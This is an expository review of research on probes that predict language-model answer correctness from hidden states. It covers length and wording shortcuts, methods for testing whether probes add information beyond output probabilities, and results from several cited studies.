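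Labels can exaggerate the effect of length. Many earlier studies graded answers by ROUGE, which measures word overlap with a reference answer, so a long answer containing the right name scores low against a two-word reference. Mistral's answers of more than 100 tokens consistently fell below the usual threshold for being graded correct, whether or not they were correct. On Natural Questions, without examples in the prompt, the AUROC of perplexity for Mistral was 0.852 with ROUGE labels and 0.584 with labels from GPT-4o-mini. Janiak and colleagues also repeated the sentences in the model's answers, which adds no information, and the AUROC under ROUGE labels rose from 0.852 to 0.964. A probe trained on such labels would learn to give long answers low scores even if length had nothing to do with truth.

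Length may still be a real symptom of error. Janiak and colleagues suggest that a model elaborates on a mistake after making it. If so, word count is a legitimate way to flag doubtful answers, and it needs far fewer resources than a probe. It is less clear that picking the shortest of several answers to the same question would help, because these AUROCs compare answers to different questions.

### Removing length from the hidden states

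One way to test a probe for this shortcut is to remove length from the hidden states and see how well the probe still performs. Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, did this for prompt length. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 passed the tests on about 40 percent of 444 programming tasks at the first attempt. A linear probe on the last token of the prompt predicted these successes with an AUROC of 0.881, averaged over 50 splits of the data. A classifier given only the number of tokens in the prompt reached 0.657.

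The method, called residualization, treats each of the 2,560 numbers in the hidden state separately. On the training tasks, it fits a straight line that predicts the number hⱼ from the prompt length L, and then keeps only what the line fails to predict:

rⱼ = hⱼ − (aⱼ + bⱼ × L)

It applies the same lines to the test tasks. A new probe trained on these remainders reached 0.842, which is 0.039 lower than the original probe, and kept most of the original's lead over prompt length.

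Fitting a straight line to prompt length and subtracting it from the hidden state removes only the linear effects of length. Suppose three prompts have 100, 200 and 300 tokens, and one number in the hidden state is 1, 0 and 1, marking prompts of unusual length. The best-fitting line is flat at ⅔, and subtracting it leaves ⅓, −⅔ and ⅓, so the middle prompt still differs from the other two. If the model did best on prompts of medium length, a linear probe could still use length to predict correctness.

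Di Cicco's other results make this explanation unlikely. Three nonlinear models that could have fit such a pattern scored between 0.642 and 0.657 when given only prompt length. If length in any form predicts success no better than that, whatever length signal remains can't account for the score of 0.842.

Other properties of the tasks could also act as shortcuts. The set mixes easy, medium and hard problems, and the study did not control for difficulty level. It also cut off each answer at 1,024 tokens, so some tasks may have failed because the program needed more room, and the probe may partly predict how long a solution must be. If longer prompts describe harder problems, using residualization to remove the effect of length also discards some information about difficulty.

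Because Di Cicco's probe reads only the prompt, it can't rank different programs written for the same task. For a probe that reads the answer, L would have to be the answer's length. Comparing right and wrong answers of about equal length would avoid assuming that the effect of length is linear.

### Confident wording and output probability

An answer can sound confident even when the model gives it a low probability. For example, a model might write "It is certainly York" after giving "York" a probability of 0.2. The reverse also happens, since a model may have learned to begin almost every answer with "I think it is probably" and then give "Hartford" a probability of 0.95. Tone is a surface feature that a reader can see without access to the model. A probe that tracks tone therefore isn't measuring output probability, even if the two often agree.

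Hedging may be a sign of doubt in a model's own answers, but in TruthfulQA it is more common in true answers, where hedging words make up about 0.5 percent of the words, compared with 0.2 percent in false ones. Myths tend to be stated without the qualifications that careful writers add to true statements. A probe trained on these answers could learn to give hedged answers higher truth scores. The effect would be small, since removing the hedging feature from Namjoo and colleagues' classifier lowers its AUROC only from 0.715 to 0.707. Their reversed test pairs don't show how much probes rely on tone, because the pairs change hedging, negation and length at the same time. Comparing a probe's scores for the same answer with and without "probably" would be a more direct test.

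The confidence a model states when asked is also text, and it too can differ from output probability. On the eight question-answering datasets, Li and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B's stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.68, compared with 0.76 for perplexity.

### When the wording is unfamiliar

The faults described so far lie in the training data or the probe, but wording can also affect how clearly the model itself separates true statements from false ones. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) examined this by rewording statements and training new probes on each reworded version. A probe trained on ordinary sentences might fail on oddly worded ones because the cues it relies on have changed. A new probe can learn whatever cues are left, so if it also does badly, the hidden states probably separate true from false less well.

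The team added typos and stray punctuation, translated statements into French and Spanish, negated them, and rearranged them in the word order of the *Star Wars* character Yoda. They used perplexity to measure how far each version lay from the text the model had learned from. For a text of N tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the probability the model gives to token i after the ones before it. If every token has a probability of 0.5, the perplexity is 2, and if every token has a probability of 0.1, it is 10. As a check, the team used OLMo, a model whose training text is public, and found that statements with high perplexity did contain word sequences that were rarer in that text.

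The experiments covered ten models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, four datasets and more than 2,000 probes. On Azaria and Mitchell's statements, probes for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct started with AUROCs of at least 0.96 and got worse as perplexity rose. When the model was asked directly whether a statement was true, the probability it gave to "true" became less reliable even faster. Probes also got worse on MMLU, OpenBookQA and TruthfulQA. The decline was just as steep on MMLU questions that the model answers correctly in their usual form, so a correct benchmark answer does not guarantee that the hidden states will mark the fact as true when it is worded differently.

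The size of the effect varied widely between models. The standardized slope of AUROC against perplexity, which is 0 if wording makes no difference, was −0.07 for Gemma-3 4B and −1.53 for Llama 3.1 70B, the largest model tested and the least robust. Robustness also varied by topic, and was high for statements about sociology and marketing but low for those about world history, which tend to be longer.

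Translation and negation broke the pattern. Translation sharply lowered the AUROC but hardly raised perplexity, so perplexity measures only part of what makes a statement unfamiliar. Negation changed neither perplexity nor the AUROC of the nonlinear probe. This helps explain why Levinstein and Herrmann's probes, trained mostly on plain sentences, failed on negated ones. The hidden states for negated statements do separate true from false, but in a way those probes had not learned.

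Some of the decline may simply have occurred because rewording changed what some statements meant. Enough typos can make a name unreadable, and machine translation can change what a sentence claims. Haller and colleagues acknowledge that several of the changes are artificial. A model's own samples rarely contain such noise, and the model usually assigns high probability to its own wording. The problem is more likely to affect a probe that scores text from elsewhere, such as a user's misspelled claim or an answer translated from another language.

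## How to test whether a probe adds information to the output probabilities

To test whether a probe adds information to the output probabilities, researchers have to combine the two and measure the improvement over the output probabilities alone. Comparing their separate AUROCs isn't enough, because a probe can have a higher AUROC without containing any information the output lacks, and a probe with a lower AUROC can still improve a score built from the output.

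### Defining incremental information

Let T be 1 if an answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, let O be the output probabilities or some summary of them, and let H be the hidden state. The incremental information in H is

I(T; H | O) = L(O) − L(O, H)

Here L(O) is the lowest average log loss that any predictor of T can achieve from O, and L(O, H) is the lowest achievable from O and H together. Log loss is the error measure that logistic regression minimises, apart from the penalty on large weights. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. The incremental information is zero if, among answers with the same O, the hidden state is unrelated to which ones are right, and positive otherwise.

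If the output probabilities of the imaginary model with 1,000 answers show only whether it was confident or unsure, the lowest average loss is 0.470 nats. If the hidden state also shows which of the confident answers concern minor historical figures, the loss falls to 0.365 nats, so the incremental information is 0.105 nats. All of it comes from the subject of the question, so a positive result doesn't show that a probe detects truth.

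### What the final hidden state can repeat

A language model computes its next-token probabilities from the final hidden state h. It multiplies h by a fixed matrix, which gives one number per token in the vocabulary, called a logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(wᵢ·h) / Σⱼ exp(wⱼ·h)

where wᵢ is the matrix row for token i. A sufficiently flexible probe on h can therefore always repeat the next-token probabilities, or any score based on them. If it only equals output probability, it may be doing nothing else.

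A linear probe can reproduce only some of these scores exactly. It can reproduce the log odds between two tokens, such as "true" and "false", because log pᵢ − log pⱼ equals (wᵢ − wⱼ)·h. But log pᵢ alone also includes the logarithm of the sum of exponentiated logits over all tokens, which *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (2025) notes is not a linear function of h. Entropy isn't linear in h either.

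Each difference between two log probabilities is a linear equation in the final hidden state h, and the vocabulary gives far more of these equations than h has entries. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) uses this to show that the complete next-token distribution contains all the information in h, as long as enough of the equations are independent. The final hidden state can therefore add information only to a summary of the output, such as the probability of the chosen token.

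How much a probe seems to add depends on what the summary of the output leaves out. Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (*What do your logits know?*, 2026) asked three vision-language models with 7 to 11 billion parameters whether a certain object was in an image. The two highest logits, for "yes" and "no", mainly reflected things that affected the answer, such as noise added to the image. Larger sets of logits also revealed properties nobody had asked about, such as the size and material of a sphere. If researchers keep only two logits as O, a hidden state can appear to add information that was in the logits they discarded.

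### Middle layers, whole answers and repeated samples

Under a strict reading of the definition, later layers lose little of the information a probe could find in a middle layer, even though the model doesn't compute its output directly from that layer. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that different input texts lead to different hidden states, so the states determine the text exactly.

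This makes the strict definition hard to use. If O is a summary, an unrestricted predictor could reconstruct the question and the answer from H and look up the truth in an encyclopedia. H would then appear to add almost everything there is to know about correctness, even in a model with random parameters, for which the proof also holds. If O is the complete distribution, H adds nothing, because *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches an extension of the proof in which the output also determines the text. (Both arguments treat activations as exact real numbers, whereas computers round them.)

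*Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) avoids this problem by limiting the predictor to a chosen family, such as linear probes. It measures usable information, which is the reduction in log loss that the best member of the family achieves. For example, an encrypted document contains the same information about its topic as the original, but a simple classifier can use only the original.

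Hewitt and colleagues' method trains one probe on the output probabilities (O) joined to the hidden state (H), and another on O joined to a row of zeros, so that both probes have the same number of inputs. The gain is the first probe's performance minus the second's. Comparing a probe trained on H alone with one trained on O alone would miss added information in some cases. For example, a hidden state that marked only a model's rare confident errors would predict correctness less well than output probability does, yet it would add information that output probability lacks. Hewitt and colleagues found a similar case in RoBERTa, an older language model, where comparing separate probes suggested that later layers lose information about parts of speech. The joint probes showed that those layers lose mainly information that the input layer already contained.

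Choosing O is harder when answers have several tokens. A final hidden state gives the probabilities of the next token only, while an answer's probability is a product over several positions. A probe at one position can't recompute that product directly, but attention lets the hidden state there carry information about earlier tokens. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) used ridge regression, a linear regression with a penalty on large weights, to predict the length-adjusted log probability of the text so far from hidden states. The predictions were moderately accurate, and adding that log probability as an input to a grammaticality probe improved the probe little. A probe's score may therefore partly repeat the whole answer's probability, which is a reason to include that probability in O.

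Answer frequency is how often a model gives the same answer across repeated samples. When the model answers immediately, the answer's probability already gives its expected frequency, apart from differences in wording. When the model reasons first, the frequency averages over many chains of thought, and the hidden state in one sample reflects only one of them. A probe could then beat that sample's token probabilities by predicting how often the answer would recur in other samples. This would add information when only one sample is drawn, but it might add nothing to a count of the answers in ten samples.

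### A gain from a number that contains nothing new

*Routing Probes Can Improve Without New Information* (Liang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) uses a small example to show a drawback of limiting the probe family. In Proposition 1, the internal signal R equals O², where O is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability. R adds no information because anyone who knows O can calculate it. The answer is right with probability σ(R), where σ is the same function as in the formula for a correctness probe.

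| O | R | Chance of a right answer | Best linear probe on O | Linear probe on O and R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | 0.731 | 0.654 | 0.731 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.654 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.731 | 0.654 | 0.731 |

A linear probe on O has the form σ(aO + b), so its score must rise with O, fall with O or stay constant. The true chance is high at both ends of O's range and low in the middle. A nonzero slope a would raise the score at one end and lower it at the other, which increases the average loss because the true chance is the same at both ends. The best choice is therefore a = 0, which gives every case the average chance, 0.654. With R as a second input, the probe can give O zero weight and return σ(R), which exactly equals the true chance.

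The log loss falls from 0.6449 to 0.6192, a gain of about 0.0257 nats, and the AUROC rises from 0.5 to 0.61, yet I(T; R | O) is zero. More data would not change this, because the figures are already for the best possible probes. Padding the first probe with zeros would not help either, because the added weight has no effect. The copy does not have to be exact. When Liang and colleagues added random noise between −½ and ½ to R, the gain was still 0.019 nats.

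The gain vanishes if the probe on O can fit a nonlinear relationship, for example by receiving O² as an input or by fitting a separate score for each value of O. A similar false gain could arise in a language model if accuracy varied nonlinearly with output probability and some number in the hidden state happened to follow the same curve. A linear probe on thousands of hidden numbers would then outperform a straight line fitted to one output probability, whether or not the probe used any additional information.

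### An audit with no information to find

Liang and colleagues then measured how often such false gains occur in practice, using image classifiers built from vision transformers rather than language models. The internal signals were routing signals, which describe how a network directs information, such as which of several specialised parts processes an image. T recorded whether the classifier's first choice was right.

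We can't tell from real labels whether a gain is false, because nobody knows how much information the routing signals really add. The team therefore kept each image's real outputs and routing signals but replaced the labels. On half of the images, they fitted a logistic function that predicts correctness from the classifier's confidence alone. On the other half, they drew new labels at random with the probabilities given by that function. The routing signals then held no information about the new labels beyond what confidence already gave, however closely the signals were related to confidence.

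Six classifiers, each with 100 sets of new labels, gave 600 comparisons. A small neural probe with 64 hidden units showed a gain from routing in 308 of them, while a linear probe showed none. Proposition 1 can't explain these gains, because the labels came from a logistic function of confidence, which the probe on confidence could represent.

The fault was in how the software chose which version of the probe to keep. A neural probe is trained over many passes through the data, and the software kept the version, or checkpoint, with the highest accuracy on validation data, while the comparison used log loss. Accuracy depends only on whether a score is above or below 0.5, so raising the score of a right answer from 0.51 to 0.99 leaves accuracy unchanged but lowers its log loss from 0.67 to 0.01.

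To isolate this cause, Liang and colleagues trained each probe for 100 passes and picked two checkpoints from the same run, one by accuracy and one by log loss. Choosing by accuracy selected the confidence-only probe from pass 18 on average and the probe with routing from pass 37. This left the confidence-only probe far from its best, and routing appeared to help in 50 of 120 comparisons. When they chose by log loss, routing appeared to help in none. In a second implementation, switching from accuracy to log loss reduced the number of false gains from 83 to zero. That implementation also produced 80 false gains when the team replaced the routing signals with noise, so a poorly chosen checkpoint for the baseline can make random numbers look informative.

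Logistic regression has no checkpoints to choose, so the linear probes common in this field avoid this fault. Neural probes such as Azaria and Mitchell's may have it, and it is unknown how often it affects language-model studies. Linear probes can still have a related problem if researchers tune the hidden-state probe over dozens of layers and penalties but leave the output baseline at its default settings.

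Removing the false gains did not make the comparison a good test. Liang and colleagues next added an artificial signal of known strength and ran 20 trials in each of two settings, using log loss to choose checkpoints for both methods. For each setting, the table shows the number of trials in which each method showed a gain.

| Strength of the added signal | Direct comparison of losses | Conditional permutation test |
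|---|---|---|
| None | 0 and 0 | 0 and 1 |
| About 0.005 nats | 0 and 0 | 11 and 10 |
| About 0.01 nats | 1 and 0 | 20 and 19 |

With the 0.005-nat signal, the probe with the extra inputs still had a higher average loss than the probe without them. Fitting weights to 8 or 22 extra inputs probably introduced more error than the weak signal could offset, though the team did not separate this from other effects of training. A hidden state with thousands of numbers could make the problem worse. Going back to choosing by accuracy would not help. In one setting, that version showed a gain in 16 of 20 trials with the 0.005-nat signal and in 11 of 20 without any signal.

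### Shuffling among answers with similar outputs

The conditional permutation test compares the real gain with the gains from shuffled data. The simplest form, which *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) calls a local permutation test, swaps hidden states only between answers with the same O. If H adds no information beyond O, these swaps should not change how well a probe works.

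Suppose six answers have an output probability of 0.9, and two of them are wrong. If a probe scores those two lowest, randomly shuffling the six scores would give the same result once in 15 times. Suppose another six answers have an output probability of 0.6, and three of them are wrong. If the probe also scores those three lowest, shuffling would match that once in 20 times, so the chance of both results is 1/15 × 1/20, or 1 in 300. That would be good evidence that the probe's score contains information that the output probabilities don't.

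Shuffling hidden states among all answers would not test whether H adds information to O, because it also breaks the link between H and O. In Proposition 1, shuffling R freely would remove the gain of 0.0257 nats and make R look informative. Shuffling R only among cases with the same O leaves the gain unchanged, since those cases all have the same R, and the test correctly finds no new information.

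Exact matches are rare when O consists of one or more continuous numbers. Berrett, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *The conditional permutation test for independence while controlling for confounders*, therefore make some shuffles more likely than others. They first estimate q(H | O), how likely each hidden state is given the output. They then draw each shuffle with probability proportional to the product of q over all the new pairs of outputs and hidden states, so a confident answer tends to receive a hidden state that is plausible for confident answers.

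Liang and colleagues drew 79 shuffles in this way and trained a new probe on each. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of shuffled gains at least as large as the real one) / 80

They required p to be at most 0.025 for two measures of loss, so for each measure no more than one shuffled gain could match the real one. This explains the higher sensitivity. Every shuffled probe has the same number of extra inputs as the real one, so any harm from fitting them affects both the real and shuffled probes. Every gain also uses the same probe on O alone, so fitting that probe badly can't produce a false result.

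The test is exact only if q is correct, and q has to be estimated from data. When there was no new information to detect, the test still reported some in 59 of 3,840 evaluations (1.5 percent), which is reassuring. A check of the shuffling procedure was less reassuring, because when the team doubled the number of exchange rounds for one classifier, 9 of 16 p-values moved by more than the limit they had set, and one of eight decisions changed. On the classifiers' real correctness labels, the test found evidence of new information in 12 of 176 combinations of classifier type, probe and output summary. Eight of those 12 results held under two changes to the model for q.

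The test is harder to apply to language models because Qwen3-14B's hidden states have 5,120 numbers, while the routing signals had 8 to 23. One solution is to train a probe on separate data and shuffle only its score, which is a single number. The score is computed from the hidden state, so it can't add more information to the output probabilities than the hidden state does. A positive result for the score therefore also holds for the hidden state, but a negative result applies only to that score.

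### A procedure for a language-model probe

The test first needs a strong baseline built from the output. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, combined five kinds of information: which answer the model chose, surface features such as length, the text of the answer, token probabilities together with agreement between samples, and the prompt. They fitted one classifier to each kind, then another to the five resulting scores. The comparison model received the same five scores plus a sixth from a hidden-state probe, so its final step had only one more weight to fit. They checked that the combined baseline was not clearly worse than any of its parts.

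A weak baseline makes the probe look more useful than it is. Li, Ma and Wang removed two inputs, the token probabilities and the agreement between samples, from both the baseline and the combined detector. The gain from hidden states grew, but the combined detector got worse. Their classifiers were all logistic regressions, however, so the hidden states could still have helped by supplying a curved relationship, like the one in Proposition 1, that the baseline could not fit. Adding squares of the output summaries, or fitting decision trees to them, would reduce that risk. The baseline and the combined detector should use the same loss for fitting, choosing settings and the final comparison.

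All samples for one question should go in the same set, either training or test. Otherwise the probe can learn to identify individual questions and predict correctness from the model's past results on them. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) divides the questions into five groups and scores each group with a probe trained on the other four, so no probe scores a chain of thought it was trained on. The layer and penalty should be chosen using only the training groups, as in the nested procedure that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues used for their agent runs. Even then, the same answer can appear in both the training and test data. In one of Li, Ma and Wang's tasks, training and test responses could contain the same catalogue identifiers.

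Researchers should also compare the within-question AUROC of the baseline with that of the combined model, because a probe that detects only question difficulty can lower the pooled loss. The baseline for this comparison should include answer frequency. In the permutation test, researchers can likewise exchange probe scores only between samples for the same question that have similar output probabilities.

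Researchers should report results for confident answers separately, as Wang's study of financial questions does, because a gain measured across all answers may come entirely from the unsure ones. They can use training data to set the threshold for confidence, for example an output probability above 0.9 or full agreement among samples. The baseline should still include the output summaries, because among answers that pass the threshold, those with a probability of 0.999 are probably right more often than those with 0.91.

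Uncertainty intervals should come from resampling whole questions, each with all its sampled answers, and scoring both models on the same resample. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions with ten answers each, and the answers to a question are nearly always all right or all wrong. The data then contain about 1,000 independent outcomes, and an interval that treats all 10,000 answers as independent would be about three times too narrow. Resampling fixed predictions also ignores variation from training, so it helps to repeat the fitting with different splits.

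The same gain means more when the baseline leaves less room for improvement. An increase of 0.01 covers half the distance to a perfect AUROC if the baseline is at 0.98, but only a twenty-fifth if it is at 0.75. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) recommends dividing a gain by the headroom, the difference between what the baseline explains and what the full input could explain. Nobody knows how much the full input could explain about correctness, so it is more practical to report the scores of the baseline, the probe and the combined model alongside the gain.

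Finally, researchers should test the whole procedure on data where the right result is known. They can draw new labels from the fitted baseline, as Liang and colleagues did, and count how often the procedure reports a gain when none exists. Then they can implant a signal by adding a small multiple of (T − p) to the hidden state along one direction, where T is the new label and p is the baseline's probability for it. Repeating this at several strengths shows how weak a signal the procedure can detect. If it finds an implanted signal of 0.02 nats in only a third of the trials, finding no gain with the real labels is poor evidence that the hidden states add nothing.

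## Where probes add information and where they repeat the output probabilities

Many studies of correctness probes report the probe's score alongside a score based on the model's output but don't combine the two, so the size of the probe's lead means little unless readers know how strong the output baseline was.

### A trained probe against an untrained output

An early study, *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023), tested two models that are small by today's standards, GPT2-XL (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion). Earlier work had found that probes pick right answers slightly more often than the models' own outputs do, and some researchers had compared this to deception, as if the model stated things it "knew" to be false.

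Every item had two possible answers. BoolQ consists of yes-or-no questions, SciQ of science exam questions with one wrong option each, and CREAK of true and false claims written by crowdworkers. The output's choice was the answer with the higher probability, and the probe's choice was the answer that a logistic regression on the last layer scored higher. The last column shows a weighted average of the two wherever this improved on the probe. The weight was tuned on 500 validation examples.

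| Dataset and model | Output | Probe | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ, GPT2-XL | 61.8% | 62.9% | – |
| BoolQ, GPT-J | 61.8% | 62.5% | 62.7% |
| SciQ, GPT2-XL | 76.1% | 78.8% | 79.7% |
| SciQ, GPT-J | 84.1% | 88.6% | 90.5% |
| CREAK, GPT2-XL | 51.1% | 63.5% | – |
| CREAK, GPT-J | 50.4% | 71.0% | 71.3% |

The probe's 20-point lead on CREAK may be weaker evidence of unexpressed knowledge than it looks, because the output there was right only about half the time, which is roughly chance. Liu and colleagues used a single prompt for each experiment and think better ones likely exist, especially for CREAK.

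They attribute much of the probes' advantage to better calibration on uncertain answers. In many disagreements, the output gave high probability to a wrong answer while the probe was uncertain. They use "deception" for cases where both were confident and the probe was right, without claiming that the model intends to deceive. These cases were common only on CREAK.

Poor calibration can hide information in the output. Suppose half the claims in a dataset are true, and a model gives the word "true" a probability of 0.7 after every true claim and 0.6 after every false one. A cut-off of 0.5 labels every claim true and is right half the time, while a cut-off of 0.65 is always right. A logistic regression on the output's log odds alone would learn the better cut-off from the training labels, so a trained probe should at least have to beat that baseline. AUROC doesn't depend on the cut-off and is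 1 in this example, which is one reason to prefer it to accuracy in such comparisons.

Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT2-XL on the training questions, so that the output, like the probe, benefited from labels. The tuned output beat the probe on the original model by 6.9 points on SciQ and 4.0 points on CREAK, but lost to it by 1.7 points on BoolQ. This comparison favours the output, because fine-tuning changes the whole model and not just how its probabilities are read. The SciQ result for GPT-J is stronger evidence about what each signal adds. Averaging the probe and the output gave 90.5 percent, more than either alone, so each contained information that the other lacked, at least in the form Liu and colleagues used.

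### Probes that learn the model's uncertainty

In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) designed a probe to recover information already in the model's outputs. For each question, they stored a hidden state from the model's greedy answer, then sampled ten more answers and calculated their semantic entropy. They split the questions into high and low entropy at the threshold that left the least variation within the two groups, and trained a logistic regression to predict the group from the hidden state. The method needs no answer key. Once trained, the probe estimates semantic entropy from one answer instead of ten. It can also do this from the hidden state at the last token of the question, before the model has written anything.

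Training a probe to predict the entropy of a model's sampled answers doesn't teach it to detect confident errors. If a model is asked which UK city was the first to be European City of Culture, the entropy is zero whether all ten samples say York or all ten give the correct answer, Glasgow. Training therefore pushes the probe to score both answers alike.

Kossen and colleagues tested models from Phi-3 Mini to Llama-2-70B and Llama-3-70B on four question-answering datasets. On tasks the probes weren't trained on, entropy probes predicted errors better than probes trained on correctness labels, but worse than methods that sample multiple answers. An entropy probe may therefore add information beyond the output of a single answer, but it probably adds little for someone who already has ten samples.

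They attribute the better transfer to the fact that semantic entropy is a property of the model, while correctness also depends on facts outside it. If they are right, much of what a correctness probe carries over from one task to another may be uncertainty. This agrees with Orgad and colleagues, who found that little transfer remained after they subtracted what output probabilities achieve alone.

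*Confidence Without Cause* (Mishra, Sharma and Kumar, 2026) is a more recent comparison that is fairer to the output probabilities. It uses physics problems that contain an irrelevant detail. In one, the task is to calculate an object's kinetic energy from its mass and speed, but the problem also mentions the laboratory's floor area. Each problem has four versions that differ only in the irrelevant detail, and a computer algebra system confirms that the answer stays the same. On this problem, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct correctly answered 36 joules every time, but the probability it gave that answer was about 2.8 times as high with a floor area of 10 square metres as with 80.

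Mishra and colleagues call a problem sensitive if the log probability of the right answer drops by at least 0.5 nats between versions. They trained a probe to predict sensitivity from the hidden state at the end of the prompt, and compared it with other predictors on 135 problems.

| Predictor | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Words of the prompt | 0.651 |
| Nine measures combined, including entropy and prompt length | 0.705 |
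| Entropy of the next token, fitted to the labels | 0.727 |
| Probe | 0.760 |
| Nine measures and hidden states | 0.772 |

The probe scores 0.109 higher than a baseline using the prompt's words. It scores 0.033 higher than fitted entropy, with a 95 percent interval from −0.074 to 0.141. Mishra and colleagues acknowledge that there are too few problems to settle whether the probe does better than entropy. The probe's score also comes from the best of 28 layers, with no correction for that choice.

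Adding hidden states to the nine measures raised the AUROC by 0.067 (−0.001 to 0.137), but that baseline is weak because entropy alone scored higher than all nine measures together. The gain over entropy alone is 0.045.

All of this concerns sensitivity, a property of the output. The model can be sensitive on a problem and still answer every version correctly, as it did in the kinetic energy example. Even so, a probe trained to predict correct answers predicted sensitivity with an AUROC of 0.766, slightly higher than the probe trained to predict sensitivity. The model tends to be more sensitive on hard problems, so both probes may rely partly on difficulty. However, the sensitivity probe still had an AUROC of 0.738 after Mishra and colleagues removed the part of its score explained by the correctness probe.

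### What survives on the way to the output

If a hidden state holds more information than the entropy or the probability of an answer, the extra information must be lost somewhere between them. In a test with images, Fedzechkina and colleagues located this loss by predicting properties of an image first from hidden states and then from logits. The table gives results for Qwen3-VL-8B on artificial scenes of spheres, cubes and cylinders. The yes-or-no question about an object sometimes mentioned its colour but never the number of other objects.

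| Information available | Accuracy for the object's colour (chance 0.12) | Average error in the number of other objects (baseline 2.00) |
|---|---|---|
| Best hidden state | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| Two logits, for "yes" and "no" | 0.14 | 1.78 |
| All spellings of "yes" and "no" | 0.36 | 1.67 |
| As many logits as the model has layers | 0.84 | 1.51 |
| 15 times as many | 0.85 | 0.84 |

A few dozen logits contain as much information about the colour as the best hidden state does, and several hundred contain most of its information about the other objects. Most of the information loss therefore comes from reducing the logits to one or two numbers, not from projecting the hidden state to logits. Such details are likely to survive from layer to layer because each layer of a transformer adds its result to the hidden state instead of replacing it.

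This matters for models whose hidden states are private. Several commercial services show the 20 highest logits for each token. When Fedzechkina and colleagues used only those 20, accuracy in predicting colour fell to between 0.37 and 0.48, still well above chance. A classifier trained on the same 20 logits might recover part of what a correctness probe reads, but they tested only properties of images, and the top logits may not preserve information about correctness as well.

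A probe can also separate a property that output probability mixes with others. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* trained a probe to tell ordinary English sentences from copies with words inserted, deleted or shuffled. With Gemma-2-9B, the probe then separated grammatical from ungrammatical Swedish sentences with an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.66 for the sentences' log probability per token. Log probability did better on pairs of grammatical sentences that differed only in plausibility. The probe's scores correlated only weakly with probability. An answer's probability could similarly mix its truth with how common its phrasing is and how easily its words follow one another.

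### Right answers that the output ranks too low

Gekhman and colleagues looked for facts that a model's hidden states reveal and its output does not. They measure knowledge of a fact by taking every pair of a right and a wrong answer to a question and counting how often a score ranks the right one higher:

K = (pairs in which the right answer scores higher) / (all pairs)

Two phrasings of the right answer and three wrong answers make six pairs of a right and a wrong answer. If the score orders five of them correctly, K is 0.83. K is the within-question AUROC, except that ties count as zero, so a score that reflects only the difficulty of the question gets a K of zero. A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if a score based on its internal computations has a higher average K than every score based on its output probabilities, and the difference is statistically significant.

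The study used roughly 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, where guessing rarely helps. The instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B each produced one greedy answer and 1,000 sampled answers per question, and another language model graded the answers. The study compared an internal score, from a linear probe, with three output scores: the answer's probability, the same probability adjusted for length, and the probability the model gave to the word "True" when judging the answer.

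The probe had the highest K throughout, and every difference was significant at the 0.05 level in a paired test. Its K was on average 40 percent higher than the output's, which would mean, for example, 0.70 compared with 0.50. The lead was 57 percent for Gemma and only 14 percent for Llama.

Difficulty can't explain this lead, which makes it better evidence than a pooled AUROC. But the baseline is open to the same objection as Liu and colleagues'. The probe was trained on labelled questions about the same four relations, while the three output scores were not trained at all. The definition requires the probe to beat every possible output score, and a classifier trained on all three together, or on a larger set of logits, would be a stronger baseline than any of them alone. The result shows that these models contain information that three common output scores don't capture, but that information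 could still be in the output.

In 56 percent of the questions, all 1,000 answers sampled from the model were wrong. Gekhman and colleagues added the right answer to the candidates by hand, and in 9 percent of all questions the probe ranked this added answer above every wrong one. A probe that only measured how readily the model gives an answer would have ranked it near the bottom. However, the added answers came from a database and the wrong ones from the model, so the probe might just favour the database's way of writing names. Adding wrong answers from the same database would test this.

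Returning the answer with the highest probe score improved accuracy by 12 percent relative to greedy decoding. Accuracy would have risen by another 40 percent relative to greedy decoding if the model had sampled the right answers that the probe would have ranked first. If this 40 percent corresponds to the 9 percent of questions just mentioned, greedy accuracy was about 22 percent, and the gain from 1,000 samples was under 3 percentage points. This is close to the tie between probe and majority voting that Xi and colleagues found, though the two papers are often read as contradictory.

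### Selection by type of error

Averages of this kind can hide large gains on some questions. Orgad and colleagues therefore sorted TriviaQA questions into types by how a model answered them across 30 samples, and trained probes to recognise each type from the hidden states of the greedy answer. The ranges cover four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

| Type | Pattern in 30 samples | AUROC for recognising it |
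|---|---|---|
| Consistently correct | Right in at least half | 0.81–0.88 |
| Consistently incorrect | The same wrong answer in at least half | 0.59–0.67 |
| Two competing answers | Right and wrong about equally often | 0.61–0.68 |
| Many answers | More than ten different answers | 0.84–0.90 |

These types describe the model's output, so the table shows how well a hidden state predicts the spread of further samples. The hidden state predicts a wide spread very well. Consistent errors are the hardest type to recognise, which is expected if consistent wrong answers look much like consistent right ones.

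The team then let a correctness probe choose among 30 samples from Mistral-7b-instruct. It read the exact answer tokens. Accuracy rose on all three tasks they tried, and in some types of TriviaQA question by 30 to 40 percentage points. The large gains came where the model usually gave a wrong answer but sometimes the right one, where two answers competed, and where there were many answers. (For this last group the paper names the subtype in which the right answer never appears. No choice among the samples could help there, so it presumably means the other one.)

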